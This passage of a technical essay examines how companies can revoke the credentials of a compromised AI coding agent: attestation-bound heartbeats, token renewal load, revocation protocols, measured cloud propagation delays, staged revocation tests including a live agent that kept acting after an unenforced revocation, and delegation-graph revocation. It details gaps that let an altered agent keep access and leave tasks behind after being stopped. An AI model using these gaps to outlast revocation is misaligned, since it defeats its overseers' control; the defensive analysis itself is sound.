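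The stronger argument for heartbeats is that they take less work to issue. One signature every ten seconds covers all of a parent's sub-agents, whereas separate tokens need one signature per sub-agent. Gray and Cheriton obtained the same saving by extending many leases with one broadcast.

The evidence for the design is still thin. It comes from a preprint by a single author who also built the system and tested it, mostly on one computer with simulated network conditions. The security proofs have not been machine-checked, and Deochake lists such checking as future work.

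A more basic limitation for the coding agent is that a heartbeat proves the parent is running and can use its key, but not that any harness is unchanged. If an attacker alters the parent's harness at noon, the parent can keep sending valid heartbeats all afternoon. Protected hardware stops the attacker from copying the key, but it may still sign whatever the altered harness sends it. The 40 seconds start only once somebody stops the parent.

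### Heartbeats that depend on the harness

A heartbeat could be made to depend on the state of the harness, although this is an inference from Deochake's protocol and nobody appears to have tested it. The verifier would sign the heartbeats instead of the parent agent. In each interval, the attesting environment would measure the coding agent's harness and send evidence. If the digest matched the reference value, the verifier would sign:

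SHA-256(verifier's heartbeat public key, interval number, agent's identifier, harness digest)

If the digest didn't match, the verifier would sign nothing. The service would check that the identifier in the heartbeat matches the one in the credential, so an altered agent couldn't use an unaltered agent's heartbeat.

Deochake similarly suggests, as future work, putting a hash of an agent's authorised context in the heartbeat. But this wouldn't be enough if the parent still signed the heartbeats, because an altered parent could keep including the approved hash. The signer has to receive a new measurement before signing.

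With evidence at most two seconds old, a five-second clock error and actions that take up to 30 seconds, the modified coding agent would keep its privileges for at most:

2 + 30 + 10 + 5 + 30 = 77 seconds

With five-minute tokens and no revocation, the limit was 395 seconds.

A sub-agent with an approved harness may still follow instructions from an altered parent, so the service should require a passing heartbeat for every agent in the chain, including the one at the top.

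The agent's own machine could also do the signing. A TPM can hold a key that works only while its registers contain approved values. If the attesting environment recorded the replaced test runner in such a register, the key would stop working until the next restart. The verifier would no longer have to take part in every interval, but any approved update would need a new set of register values.

### The cost of frequent renewal

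If N agents each renew a credential once per lifetime of L seconds, the verifier handles an average of N/L renewals a second. For 10,000 agents, that is about 33 a second with 300-second tokens and 1,000 a second with 10-second tokens. SPIRE renews X.509 certificates halfway through their lifetime by default, and doing the same with tokens would double these rates. The last column shows the share of time each machine would spend hashing the harness if each hash took one second and the agent renewed only at expiry.

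| Token lifetime | Renewals a second, at expiry | Renewals a second, at half the lifetime | Time spent measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.03% |
| 300 seconds | 33 | 67 | 0.3% |
| 60 seconds | 167 | 333 | 1.7% |
| 10 seconds | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10% |

Signing is a small part of the work of renewal. Deochake's program took 0.052 milliseconds to generate a heartbeat on an Apple M2 computer, so generating 1,000 a second would take about 5% of one processor core. The measurements and the exchanges between each machine and the verifier are more likely to limit the renewal rate. If many agents need the verifier's approval every ten seconds, even a short outage stops them all.

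Very short tokens create more renewal load than N/L suggests. Gray and Cheriton point out that a holder can use a lease for less than its stated length, because delivery takes time and the holder has to allow for clock error. If a ten-second token takes a second to arrive and a service's clock may be five seconds fast, the agent can count on only four seconds of use. To avoid gaps, 10,000 agents renewing every four seconds would generate 2,500 renewals a second, rather than the 1,000 given by N/L. With a 300-second token, the same allowances raise the load only from 33 to 34 renewals a second.

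If a company restarts 10,000 agents at once, they may all request new credentials together, and again one credential lifetime later. By default, SPIRE accepts 500 signing requests of each type per second from any one network address. If all the agents' requests came through a single address, a server would take 20 seconds to process them, longer than a ten-second token lasts. Adding a random delay to each agent's renewal would spread the requests out.

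Agents that act rarely don't need to renew continuously. They can ask for a token only when they are about to make a guarded call and don't have a valid one. If each agent makes R such calls a second at random times, a formula adapted from Gray and Cheriton gives the load:

renewals a second = N × R / (1 + R × L)

If 10,000 agents each make one guarded call every ten minutes on average, they need about 11 renewals a second with 300-second tokens and 16 with ten-second tokens, so shortening the token adds little load. The drawback is that most calls have to wait for a measurement and a reply from the verifier. Agents as busy as those in Deochake's test, which together made about four calls a second, would save few renewals. At one call a second each, 10,000 agents would still need about 909 renewals a second with ten-second tokens.

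Broadcasting saves much less when heartbeats depend on the harness, because each agent needs its own measurement. The verifier could still use a Merkle tree to avoid signing 1,000 separate heartbeats a second, though the number of measurements would stay the same. It would combine the hashes of all the agents that passed in pairs until one hash remained, then sign only that hash. With 10,000 agents, each would prove that it was on the list by presenting the signed hash and up to 14 others (448 bytes).

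## Withdrawing credentials before they expire

Frequent renewal makes every agent attest repeatedly so that the verifier can reject the few whose harness has changed. With revocation, tokens can last longer, and the company sends a message only when an agent fails a check. That message has to reach the services that would otherwise accept the token without checking with another system. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* notes that a token a service can validate entirely offline is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke, while consulting an intermediary slows every transaction.

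In the running example, the company's software decides at 12:01:02 to revoke the coding agent's access, and the last service starts refusing calls at 12:01:10. This eight-second propagation delay is an assumption. Researchers have measured delays from about four seconds to 23 minutes in large cloud systems.

### Requesting a revocation

RFC 7009, an OAuth standard, defines an address where a client can send a token it wants the issuer to invalidate. The Global Token Revocation draft covers requests to revoke all of a user's tokens at once. Neither request stops a deployment by itself. If the deployment service checks the token's signature and expiry time without contacting anyone, it will keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires at 12:06:05.

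According to *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026), RFC 7009 and the Global Token Revocation draft both allow for a delay before a revocation takes effect everywhere. Under RFC 7009, an invalidation may reach some servers later than others. The Global Token Revocation draft distinguishes a successful request from a completed revocation and allows an optional notice of completion. But "completed" means only that the issuer has revoked the tokens and required the user to sign in again. Services that accept the tokens don't have to confirm anything.

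A success message at 12:01:03 therefore means that the issuer has accepted the security team's request. The services still have to get this information by querying the issuer, downloading a list or receiving a message.

### Asking the issuer at each call

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) defines how a service can ask a token's issuer whether the token is still valid. Suppose the altered coding agent requests a deployment at 12:02. The deployment service sends the agent's token to the issuer. It must also send its own credentials, so that strangers cannot use the issuer to test guessed tokens. The issuer checks whether the token is genuine, unexpired and unrevoked, then replies with a short record whose only required field, "active", is true or false. For a valid token, the reply may also include the expiry time and permissions. For an invalid one, it should not give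 a reason. In this case "active" is false, so the service refuses the deployment.

Without caching, the service refuses the first call it checks after the issuer records the revocation, but it has to query the issuer and wait for an answer before every guarded call. If 10,000 agents each make one call a second, the issuer has to answer 10,000 queries a second. Richer lets services cache answers to reduce this load, "at the cost of liveness". With a five-second cache and calls at random times, the formula for on-demand renewals gives about 1,667 queries a second if one service receives all the calls. The propagation delay can then reach five seconds.

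When the network fails, the service gets no answer and has to fail open or fail closed. Failing open lets an attacker who can block the connection keep the agent's access until the token expires, while failing closed means an outage at the issuer stops every agent. If the issuer is reachable but can't determine a token's state without more information, Richer recommends answering that the token isn't active.

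An active token is one that nobody has revoked, but its holder may no longer have an approved harness. A verifier could measure the harness again before answering each introspection request, but that would turn introspection into the background-check model. If hashing the harness takes a second, this would add a second to every call.

### Downloading a list

A service can avoid asking about each token if it already has the status of all of them. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a format for this, and in 2026 the draft was queued for publication as a standard. The issuer gives each new token a position in a long row of bits and writes that position into the token. To revoke the token, the issuer changes the bit at that position. The issuer then compresses and signs the row and publishes it, either itself or through another organisation. The deployment service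 downloads the list, checks the signature and looks up the bit for the agent's token.

One download covers thousands or millions of tokens. A million one-bit entries take 125,000 bytes before compression and compress well when nearly all are the same. Looker and colleagues also count privacy as an advantage over introspection, because the issuer doesn't learn which tokens a service is checking. That matters less when the issuer and the services belong to the same company.

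The delay is the wait for the next list plus the wait for the next download. Suppose the issuer publishes a list at the start of every minute and the deployment service downloads the current list one second before the next one is published. The revocation at 12:01:02 is too late for the 12:01:00 list, so it first appears in the 12:02:00 list. The service downloads that list at 12:02:59, which makes the propagation delay 117 seconds. Downloading each list one second after it is published would cut the delay to 59 seconds.

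A service that loses its connection can still use the last list it downloaded, and the format is meant to support offline use. But an attacker who blocks downloads can keep the service relying on the agent's old status, because the old list's signature is still valid, so the service needs to limit the list's age. Once the list passes that limit, the service has the same choice as with introspection, only a few minutes later.

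Since the coding agent gets a new token every few minutes, the company could simplify revocation by keeping its own list with one bit per agent instead of one per token. For 10,000 agents, the list would take up 1,250 bytes, small enough to fetch every few seconds.

Web browsers have to check far more credentials. Firefox uses CRLite, which compresses the revocation status of public web certificates into a file that the browser downloads ahead of time. In the original 2017 design, the file contained a series of Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a compact summary of a set that matches every member but also some non-members, so a single filter of revoked certificates would make the browser reject some good ones. The publisher could find these false matches in advance because public logs list the certificates that exist. It put them in a second filter, the second filter's false matches in a third,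 and so on until none were left. The browser tried the filters in order until one didn't match. The certificate was good if that filter was odd-numbered and revoked if it was even-numbered. The version that Firefox rolled out to desktop users in 2025 replaces the Bloom filters with Clubcards, a structure based on Ribbon filters.

As with a status list, the delay depends on how often the publisher builds the file and how often the browser fetches it. An offline browser can keep using its last file, but that file doesn't include later revocations or certificates issued since. The method therefore suits agents' tokens poorly, because they could expire before any file covered them. Compression would also save little, since one bit for each of 10,000 agents takes up only 1,250 bytes.

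### Receiving pushed events

The issuer can also notify the services itself. The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, has defined the Shared Signals Framework for sending information about security events between organisations. The foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) specifies events such as the end of a session. Keycloak, an open-source identity server that Liu and colleagues used in their tests, has an experimental transmitter for these signals.

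At 12:01:02, the transmitter would sign an event stating that the coding agent's session is over, put it in a durable queue, and send it to a receiver at each service. The receiver would check the signature, store the event and acknowledge it. The next time the agent called, the service would find the event and reject the call. In the framework's other mode, polling, the receiver regularly requests new events from the transmitter, so the delay includes the wait until the next poll.

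Push is faster than polling when everything works, but it makes failures harder to notice. A service that has received nothing since noon can't distinguish a lack of revocations from a broken connection. While the transmitter retries, the service keeps accepting the altered agent. With polling, the service can detect that its request failed and start refusing risky calls. A missed heartbeat on the push connection would provide the same warning. An acknowledgement shows only that the receiver has the event, and the gateways behind it may not have acted on it yet.

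The best-documented deployment is Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE), which grew out of the Shared Signals work and became generally available in January 2022, according to Redmondmag's *Continuous Access Evaluation Now Commercially Available for Azure Active Directory Users* (2022). It first covered Microsoft's email, document and meeting services. Microsoft (2025) announced in August that it was extending CAE to the web platform of Azure DevOps, its service for hosting code repositories and running deployments.

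In Microsoft's description, a client gets an access token from Entra, the company's identity service. An administrator revokes the user's sessions, and Entra sends an event to the service the client is using. When the client next presents its token, the service looks for events about that user, rejects the token even though it hasn't expired, and returns a challenge. The client then has to ignore its stored tokens and go back to Entra, which checks everything again. Older client software can't handle the challenge without an update.

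The same return trip would suit an agent, since the verifier could require a new measurement before issuing another token. But the events that trigger CAE are the deletion or disabling of an account, a password change, the enabling of multifactor authentication, an administrator's revocation and a high risk score. A failed measurement isn't one of them, so a company would have to turn it into one, for example by having its software disable the account the agent uses.

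Microsoft adopted this design after trying shorter tokens, which it found made its services less pleasant and less reliable without eliminating the risk. It now issues tokens that last up to 28 hours in CAE sessions and maintains that this doesn't weaken security. That is true only while the events arrive. With a 28-hour token and the coding agent's other settings, the bound by expiry is:

A + L + s + F = 60 + 100,800 + 5 + 30 = 100,895 seconds

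or slightly over 28 hours. A service that misses an event and has no other source of news could go on accepting an altered agent for that long, compared with 395 seconds under five-minute tokens.

### Measured delays at cloud providers

Microsoft aims for near-real-time enforcement but warns that an event can take up to 15 minutes to reach a service, the same figure it gave when it first rolled out CAE. Kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* reports much shorter delays, recorded by an unnamed researcher in February 2026. After an administrator disabled a test account, it could still query Microsoft's interface for about nine seconds. In a second run, the old token stopped working about 25 seconds after the command. Two runs on one account give a rough idea of the usual delay but can't test the 15-minute limit.

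Under CAE, a service can enforce a rule about network addresses immediately, because it already has a copy of the rule and can check where the call comes from. But if an administrator changes a policy or removes somebody from a group, the change can take up to a day to reach every service, or two hours in the cases Microsoft has optimised. A company that tries to stop the coding agent by removing it from the "deployers" group could therefore wait a day for the change to take full effect. Microsoft advises customers who need an immediate effect to revoke the user's sessions as well.

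In the 2025 study *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, Agavriloae found that deleted AWS keys and withdrawn permissions kept working for about four seconds. AWS's records show the change at once, but it takes time to reach the servers that check calls. AWS has since stopped deleted keys from creating new ones during the gap, though Agavriloae reports that the delay otherwise remains. He recommends blocking the compromised account with a policy set at the organisation level, which the account can't alter, before deleting its keys. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* acknowledges the delay and advises customers to verify that a change has spread before their systems depend on it.

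Google's delays vary far more. Leon ran ten trials over two days for *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, published in May 2026. In each trial he created an API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The shortest delay was nearly eight minutes, the median about 16 and the longest nearly 23. Google's console displays a message that a deleted key can no longer make requests. Leon reported the problem, and Google closed the report as "won't fix". Leon understands Google to regard the delay as a known property of the system and not a security flaw.

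Access didn't fade steadily either. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Even a 5% success rate is useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If each request reached a server at random, an attacker who sent 40 requests in ten seconds would have an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Success rates also varied by location. In five further trials, machines in the United States and Europe typically succeeded with about 49% of their requests over the whole period, compared with 22% for a machine in Asia. A company that tests a deleted key from one office may therefore conclude too early that it no longer works. Leon adds that a higher request rate than his might reveal longer delays, and suggests treating every deletion as a 30-minute operation.

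Other Google credentials stop working much sooner. Leon found that a deleted service account key, the type meant for programs, stopped working in about five seconds. A newer type of key for Google's Gemini models took about a minute to stop working. The Kabinet researcher disabled a service account instead of deleting its key, and also measured a delay of about five seconds.

The table puts these delays into the coding agent's revocation bound. The other three terms, M, D and F, add up to 92 seconds.

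| Credential and action | Propagation delay | Bound by revocation |
|---|---|---|
| AWS keys or permissions, withdrawn | about 4 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Google service account key, deleted | about 5 seconds | 97 |
| Microsoft account, disabled, two runs | 9 and 25 seconds | 101 and 117 |
| Newer Gemini key, deleted | about 1 minute | 152 |
| Microsoft's documented maximum | 15 minutes | 992 |
| Google API key, deleted, longest of ten trials | nearly 23 minutes | 1,472 |

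If the delay exceeds 303 seconds, a five-minute token expires before the revocation takes effect. Short tokens alone would therefore remove the coding agent's access sooner than CAE would in Microsoft's documented worst case. Google API keys normally have no expiry date, so the company can't rely on expiry to end access during those 23 minutes. Replacing an API key with a service account key would save more time than any increase in how often the company measures the harness.

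All these tests used working networks. When AWS's regions lose contact with one another, AWS usually keeps accepting existing credentials, and users with long-term keys can keep signing in indefinitely. Customers may be unable to remove accounts or permissions during the interruption, and recent changes may not apply. Programs can still get new temporary credentials from a regional server for at least 24 hours. AWS has in effect chosen to fail open, which keeps its customers' systems running. An altered agent in a cut-off region could therefore keep its access for as long as the interruption lasts, and then until its latest credential expires.

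### Revoking after a failed measurement

To revoke credentials within two seconds of finding a mismatched digest, the company has to connect the verifier to these systems without a person in between. The verifier should first stop issuing tokens to the coding agent, then ask other issuers, such as the cloud provider, to revoke what they have issued, and then notify the services. If it notified the services first, the agent might obtain another token after the services had processed the message. The message could tell services to refuse any token issued to this agent before 12:01:02, so that once the company has repaired the agent, it can resume work with a new token.

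Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory applied this idea to cloud servers in 2016 with Keylime, an open-source system. Its verifier repeatedly asks each server for evidence signed by a TPM and compares the reported file hashes with an approved list. If a check fails, Keylime notifies the other machines, which can then stop trusting the server's keys. Keylime was built to check servers, so a company using it for an agent would have to add the agent's prompts, tools and permission rules to the approved list.

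*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) proposes a similar link for agents. It puts a separate program, the authenticator, between the agent and its keys. The keys, a different one for each service, stay in secure hardware, and a person signs a mandate that limits what the agent may do with them. Before each signature made with a key, the authenticator checks that the mandate allows the action and that the machine still meets the required level of protection.

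This design revokes a credential when the mandate expires, an administrator decides to revoke it, the user's session at the identity provider ends, the signed log of the agent's actions has a break, or re-attestation fails. A service also revokes a credential if the counter in the agent's signatures fails to increase, which suggests that somebody has copied the key. The authenticator uses Shared Signals to send a signal when attestation fails and to receive notice of revocations from the identity provider, after which it destroys the agent's keys.

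Destroying the key could shorten the propagation delay considerably, although this is an inference from the design. The agent's access tokens are key-bound, so every call needs a new signature from the authenticator. Once the key is gone, unexpired tokens become useless at every service, including those that haven't received the revocation signal, so the message has to reach only the authenticator. Destroying the key would not end a session that a service had already opened and no longer checks, and it works only if the attacker hasn't captured the authenticator. Ganesan excludes attackers with administrator rights on a developer's machine.

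Whether the altered test runner would fail attestation depends on the machine. Ganesan defines four levels of protection. At the highest, which is possible in some cloud environments, the hardware isolates both the agent's code and its keys, and the evidence includes a measurement of the runtime, the program that launches the agent. Developers' machines typically reach only the second-highest level, where hardware protects the keys but not the software, so somebody could replace the test runner without affecting the keys and the attestation would still pass. To detect the change, the company would have to add a harness digest to the evidence. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, so nobody has measured the design's delay between a failed check and a refused call.

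## When a revocation has taken effect

A system can report that it has revoked the coding agent's access while the deployment service still accepts the agent's calls, because the report may mean only that the issuer has recorded the decision. People also use "revoked" for an agent that has lost its current session but kept its registration. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, treats such an agent as a dormant threat because other systems may still trust it.

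### Six stages of a revocation

Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages. In their design, gateways are the enforcement points between an agent and its tools, and an effect is a change that a call makes, such as a new file or a deployment.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed event in a durable queue |
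| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event |
| C3 | The receiver has checked the event's signature and stored it durably |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored an instruction to refuse the agent and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No guarded effect has got through any gateway during a stated period after the revocation |

A revocation is complete only if C0 holds and every gateway has reached both C4 and C5. The stages in between help an engineer find where a delivery stopped, but they don't count towards completion.

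In the running example, the propagation delay ends when the last service reaches C4. Suppose the receiver acknowledges the event at 12:01:04 and the last service starts refusing calls at 12:01:10. A company that measures the delay only up to the acknowledgement will record two seconds instead of eight. Effects can continue after C4 because actions the services have already accepted may still be running.

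Liu and colleagues prove that nobody can confirm a revocation from the first four stages (C0 to C3) alone. They compare two cases with identical records for those stages. In one, every gateway receives the instruction and refuses the agent. In the other, a receiver stores the event but fails to pass it to one gateway, which then accepts a call. An observer who sees only these records must give the same answer in both cases. Answering "complete" would be wrong in the second case, and any other answer would fail to confirm the revocation in the first.

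The proof doesn't apply if the observer has an additional guarantee, such as a maximum delivery time or gateways that refuse every call without a recent heartbeat. Otherwise, the observer needs evidence from the gateways and from the systems where effects would appear.

### An acknowledged revocation that four gateways never received

To test this kind of failure, Liu and colleagues set up 16 machines on AWS, eight of them gateways. Keycloak sent revocation events to two receivers, A and B, which each passed them on to four gateways. Another machine made 225 calls, each of which would create a file or a database row if a gateway accepted it. The researchers counted effects by inspecting the files and the database instead of relying on the gateways' replies.

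The fault was a single network rule on receiver B's machine that blocked messages from receiver B to its four gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the gateways could still receive calls and carry them out. Each test block included a normal revocation, one with the fault, and a recovery after the researchers removed the rule. They ran 30 blocks, then built a second set of 16 machines and ran 30 more.

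The gateways refused every call when delivery was normal. In each of the 30 blocks with the fault, receiver B acknowledged and stored the event, but its gateways accepted all 112 calls assigned to them. Every call had an effect, for a total of 1,680 files and 1,680 database rows, and the second deployment produced the same totals. Receiver A's gateways refused all their calls throughout. Once the rule was gone, receiver B's gateways returned their receipts and refused the agent too.

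The 112 calls are 49.78% of 225 because receiver B served half the gateways, and the researchers had divided the calls almost evenly among all eight before the test began. If the blocked receiver had served only one gateway with 28 calls, the figure would have been 12.4%. The experiment shows what happens once this fault occurs but doesn't measure how often it occurs in practice. The 60 identical blocks show that the test is repeatable, but they aren't 60 independent observations of real systems, because the layout fixed the result in advance.

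The setup was also narrow. Both deployments used one cloud region, one version of Keycloak with an experimental feature, and one type of fault. Liu and colleagues wrote the receivers, the gateways and the program that translated Keycloak's events into revocations. They partly addressed this by repeating the test on one machine with Open Policy Agent, an independently maintained policy engine. Again, 112 of the 225 calls got through.

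If this fault affected the coding agent, the deployment service would keep accepting the agent's token until 12:06:05, as if the message had been lost. But the sender would have received an acknowledgement, so it would not try again as it would after a lost message.

Adding a second delivery route doesn't necessarily help, because once a receiver has acknowledged a pushed event, Keycloak treats it as delivered and doesn't send it again when the receiver polls for new events. A missing C4 receipt would be a better trigger for a repair.

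Liu and colleagues simulated an independent repair route for 1,000 gateways. With delivery to 20% of them blocked, push delivery plus repair let through 0.877 revoked calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways regularly polled a log. With 50% blocked, revoked calls rose only to 1.663 per gateway, but repair used 9.5 messages per gateway, which the researchers report as a failure because it exceeded the limit of 8.1 they had set in advance.

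### The test with a live agent

The 225 calls followed a script, whereas a real agent can react to a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore tested an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks that require tools. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. They chose ten tasks involving files or databases and ran each twice under every condition. In the revocation tests, they revoked the agent's access after its first tool call finished but before the agent saw the result. They waited until both receivers had verified the event, then let the agent continue.

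| | Normal enforcement | Revocation stored but not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls accepted | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

Agents whose calls were refused gave up after about two later calls per run, while agents whose calls were accepted made about 19, so the two totals cover different sequences of calls. Only 145 of the 344 accepted calls changed anything, and in two runs none of the later calls did.

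This test used one model on one machine, and the agent completed its task in only four of the 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation. It shows that a working agent can exploit the gap but does not estimate how much damage a more capable agent would do.

### Confirming that access has ended

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that checks for all six stages. An operator first registers the gateways, the expected calls and the observation period. The monitor then reports the revocation as complete, partial, indeterminate or violated. If an effect gets through, the verdict stays "violated" even if the missing receipt arrives later.

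The researchers compared this approach with two simpler rules on eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Treating C3 as completion gave the wrong answer in seven cases, and treating C4 as completion did so in five. The monitor was right in all eight, but the cases came from its own test suite. Recording receipts from 1,024 gateways took 3.8 seconds, which delays confirmation but not enforcement.

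The verdict covers only registered gateways. If the company forgets to register a staging server that accepts the same tokens, the monitor can report a complete revocation while the coding agent still has access to that server. The monitor also accepts the evidence for C0 to C2 without checking it independently.

Liu and colleagues suggest that, while receipts are missing, a high-impact workflow could pause new tool calls or check each one with a central service. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, calls for a report of any component that the revocation couldn't reach, and for people to handle the incident if the revocation takes longer than its declared limit. With the coding agent's settings, the alarm should go off if any receipt is still missing at 12:01:10.

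### Jobs already accepted and actions half done

Even if every service is refusing the coding agent by 12:01:10, the agent may already have scheduled a deployment for midnight, copied customer data, or sent a request whose result nobody knows. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that what a revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. The table applies this to the coding agent.

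| State of the action | What refusing new calls achieves | What else the company needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't requested it | Prevents it | Nothing |
| A service has queued it | Doesn't stop it | Cancel it, or recheck the agent's authority before it starts |
| The request timed out | Blocks a retry | Find out whether the original request succeeded |
| The agent has copied data into its workspace | Blocks further reads from the source | Control what happens to the copy |
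| The agent has sent data to an outsider | Doesn't recall it | Respond to the leak |

Timeouts are especially hard to handle. If the coding agent requests a deployment at 12:01:05 and gets no reply, the new version may or may not be live. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request, the authority behind it and its unknown outcome until the service can confirm what happened.

Many services give each operation an identifier so that they can recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. This works less well with agents, because after a timeout an agent may change the request, split it into parts or switch to another tool, and the new attempt then lacks the original identifier. A company that repairs the coding agent and lets it resume work should therefore find out whether the first deployment went through before allowing another.

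Stopping the agent can even start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that launches a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. An attacker could use the altered test runner to leave such a program behind. Its calls would fail if it relied on the coding agent's revoked token, but it could still act with a separate cloud credential. The paper's remedy is to disable the waiting task before stopping the agent. This requires a record of the work each agent has started or delegated and the permissions that work uses.

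### A sub-agent with two sources of authority

The coding agent may also have delegated authority to other agents. Suppose the company authorises both the coding agent and a separate release agent. Each of them delegates to a build agent, which delegates to an upload agent:

- company → coding agent → build agent → upload agent
- company → release agent → build agent → upload agent

There is only one build agent and one upload agent, so the two paths share their last arrow. If the company revokes the coding agent, should the build agent lose its access too?

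Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, answer this by treating each arrow as a separate signed delegation that someone can revoke. VERA stands for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, and an edge is one arrow in the graph. An agent is authorised if at least one unbroken path connects it to a trusted starting point, which here is the company. If G is the graph and reach(G) is the set of agents connected to the company, revoking edge *e* should remove authority from:

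T(*e*) = reach(G) − reach(G without *e*)

An agent loses all authority if every path from the company to it used the revoked edge. Removing the coding agent's delegation to the build agent leaves all four agents connected to the company, so none of them loses all authority. If the company instead revokes its own delegation to the coding agent, only the coding agent loses all authority. Without the release agent's delegation, the build and upload agents would lose all authority too.

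A simpler system might revoke everything below the withdrawn edge, which would disable the build and upload agents and interrupt the release agent's legitimate work. A system that follows delegations only within one organisation can revoke too little. If another company runs the upload agent and that agent gets its authority only from the coding agent, the system would revoke the build agent but miss the upload agent.

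When a company revokes several delegations at once, as it may during an incident, the effects need to be calculated together. Revoking either delegation to the build agent leaves the other path intact, so no agent loses all authority, but revoking both cuts off the build and upload agents. In a test with random graphs, calculating each revocation separately and combining the results missed at least one agent that had lost all authority in about 21% of nearly 40,000 cases.

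Other organisations can check the result without consulting a central service. VERA supplies a path of signed delegations for each agent that keeps its authority and, for each agent that loses it, a signed list of all the delegations that agent had accepted. Without this list, someone could hide the release agent's delegation and make the build agent appear disconnected. VERA's checker rejected all 40 attempts at this kind of forgery. The check still relies on each organisation not signing a false list.

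### How VERA performed on agent workflows

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested VERA on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for combining agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, producing 500 traces. Thirteen of the combinations included an agent with more than one parent. In 320 revocations where a shared agent had another source of authority, VERA always preserved that agent, while revoking everything below the edge always removed it.

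Across 1,960 revocations, the simpler method removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases. The method limited to one organisation did so in 49%, and it missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed an organisational boundary. VERA was right in every case, but its own definition was the standard of correctness, so the useful result is how often the other methods differ from it.

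The 20 repetitions mainly tested the software's stability, so the evidence about workflow structure comes from 25 controlled cases. The researchers also found some evidence in other people's software. Of the 47 graphs they extracted from 28 LangGraph applications, 31 contained an agent or other component with several parents. But many of those graphs had loops, and VERA's calculation requires a graph without them.

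In a graph of 2,000 agents, finding which ones lose authority took about two milliseconds, and checking the signed proof took 464 milliseconds. A service can do this once when a revocation arrives and store the result, instead of repeating the check for every call.

VERA's rule assumes that either parent can authorise the build agent alone. If company policy requires both to approve, removing either delegation should end the agent's authority. VERA also leaves delivery to other systems, so a correct list of agents doesn't ensure that every gateway enforces it.

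A second source of authority also does not show that the build agent is safe. The altered coding agent may have given the build agent malicious instructions or changed its harness. The company should measure the build agent's harness again before relying on the release agent's delegation, and inspect any work the build agent received from the coding agent.

### Root-scoped quiescence

VERA determines which agents keep their authority, but not what happens to work they have already started. Suppose the altered coding agent asks the build agent to prepare a deployment, and the build agent puts the job in a queue. Disabling the build agent would interrupt the release agent's work and might not stop the queued job. Leaving the build agent enabled could let the job run on the coding agent's revoked authority.

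Zhu and Wang address this with root-scoped quiescence. A root is a source of authority that an organisation can retire separately, so other work can continue. In this graph, the company's grant to the coding agent is one root and its grant to the release agent is another. Quiescence means that no registered service can accept another guarded action under the retired grant, and every relevant action accepted earlier has been accounted for.

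The protocol works as follows:

1. A central ledger retires the coding agent's grant and records which services and messages still depend on it. Nobody can issue or delegate new authority under that grant.
2. The system finds the jobs that the grant authorised. Each job records the authority it actually used, so the release agent's grant doesn't automatically cover a job from the coding agent.
3. Each service installs a fence, a check that rejects later attempts to act under the retired grant. If the service accepted an action before its fence was in place, it issues a receipt for that action.
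4. The system closes each remaining job or transfers it to another valid grant. A transfer requires a new authorisation check and can't change or expand the operation.
5. The system matches every message between services with a record that the recipient accepted it, the fence rejected it, or it expired.
6. A verifier combines the evidence and returns one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate.

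The fifth step is necessary because two services can correctly report that they have no work left while a message is still travelling between them. The protocol also allows for jobs that need several grants at once. If the queued deployment needs approval from both the coding agent and the release agent, it can't proceed if it loses either one.

Zhu and Wang prove, under demanding assumptions, that the verifier never declares quiescence while the retired grant can still authorise a new action. They assume that the company registers every relevant service, that each service enforces its fence, and that the records include every job and message. If a service can neither list its pending work nor install a fence, an outside observer can't tell whether a delayed job remains, so the verdict is indeterminate however long the company waits.

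The researchers tested a local implementation on 17 cases. In the main comparison, a worker scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. In both tests that only cancelled the task, the worker acknowledged the cancellation but the action still went through. It also went through when the system retired the grant without installing a fence. With a fence, the system rejected the action in both tests. It also rejected the action after a restart and when a process that had loaded the old state tried to act.

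A separately written checker gave the expected result in all 17 cases. It also rejected 44 altered records, even though the researchers had recalculated the hashes to match. The tests used no external services, and the effects were harmless entries in a local ledger. The tests therefore support the implementation's logic but don't show that existing queues, cloud services or agent protocols can provide the necessary fences and records.

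If the company retires the coding agent's grant at 12:01:02 and the deployment service installs its fence at 12:01:10, a deployment accepted at 12:01:06 can still finish. Quiescence doesn't reverse that deployment, but the company can use the receipt to identify which deployment to inspect.

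## Whether privileges can be removed before an attacker acts

In the running example, the altered coding agent loses its privileges at most 100 seconds after the attacker replaces the test runner. A company might hope that this is too little time for anyone to do damage. Written out in full, the argument for that hope has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A modified harness gives the attacker the agent's privileges and nothing more.
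2. Harm takes at least a time E, counted from the modification.
3. Once the agent loses its privileges, the harm stops.
4. Therefore, an exposure window shorter than E prevents the harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is true of some attacks and false of others.

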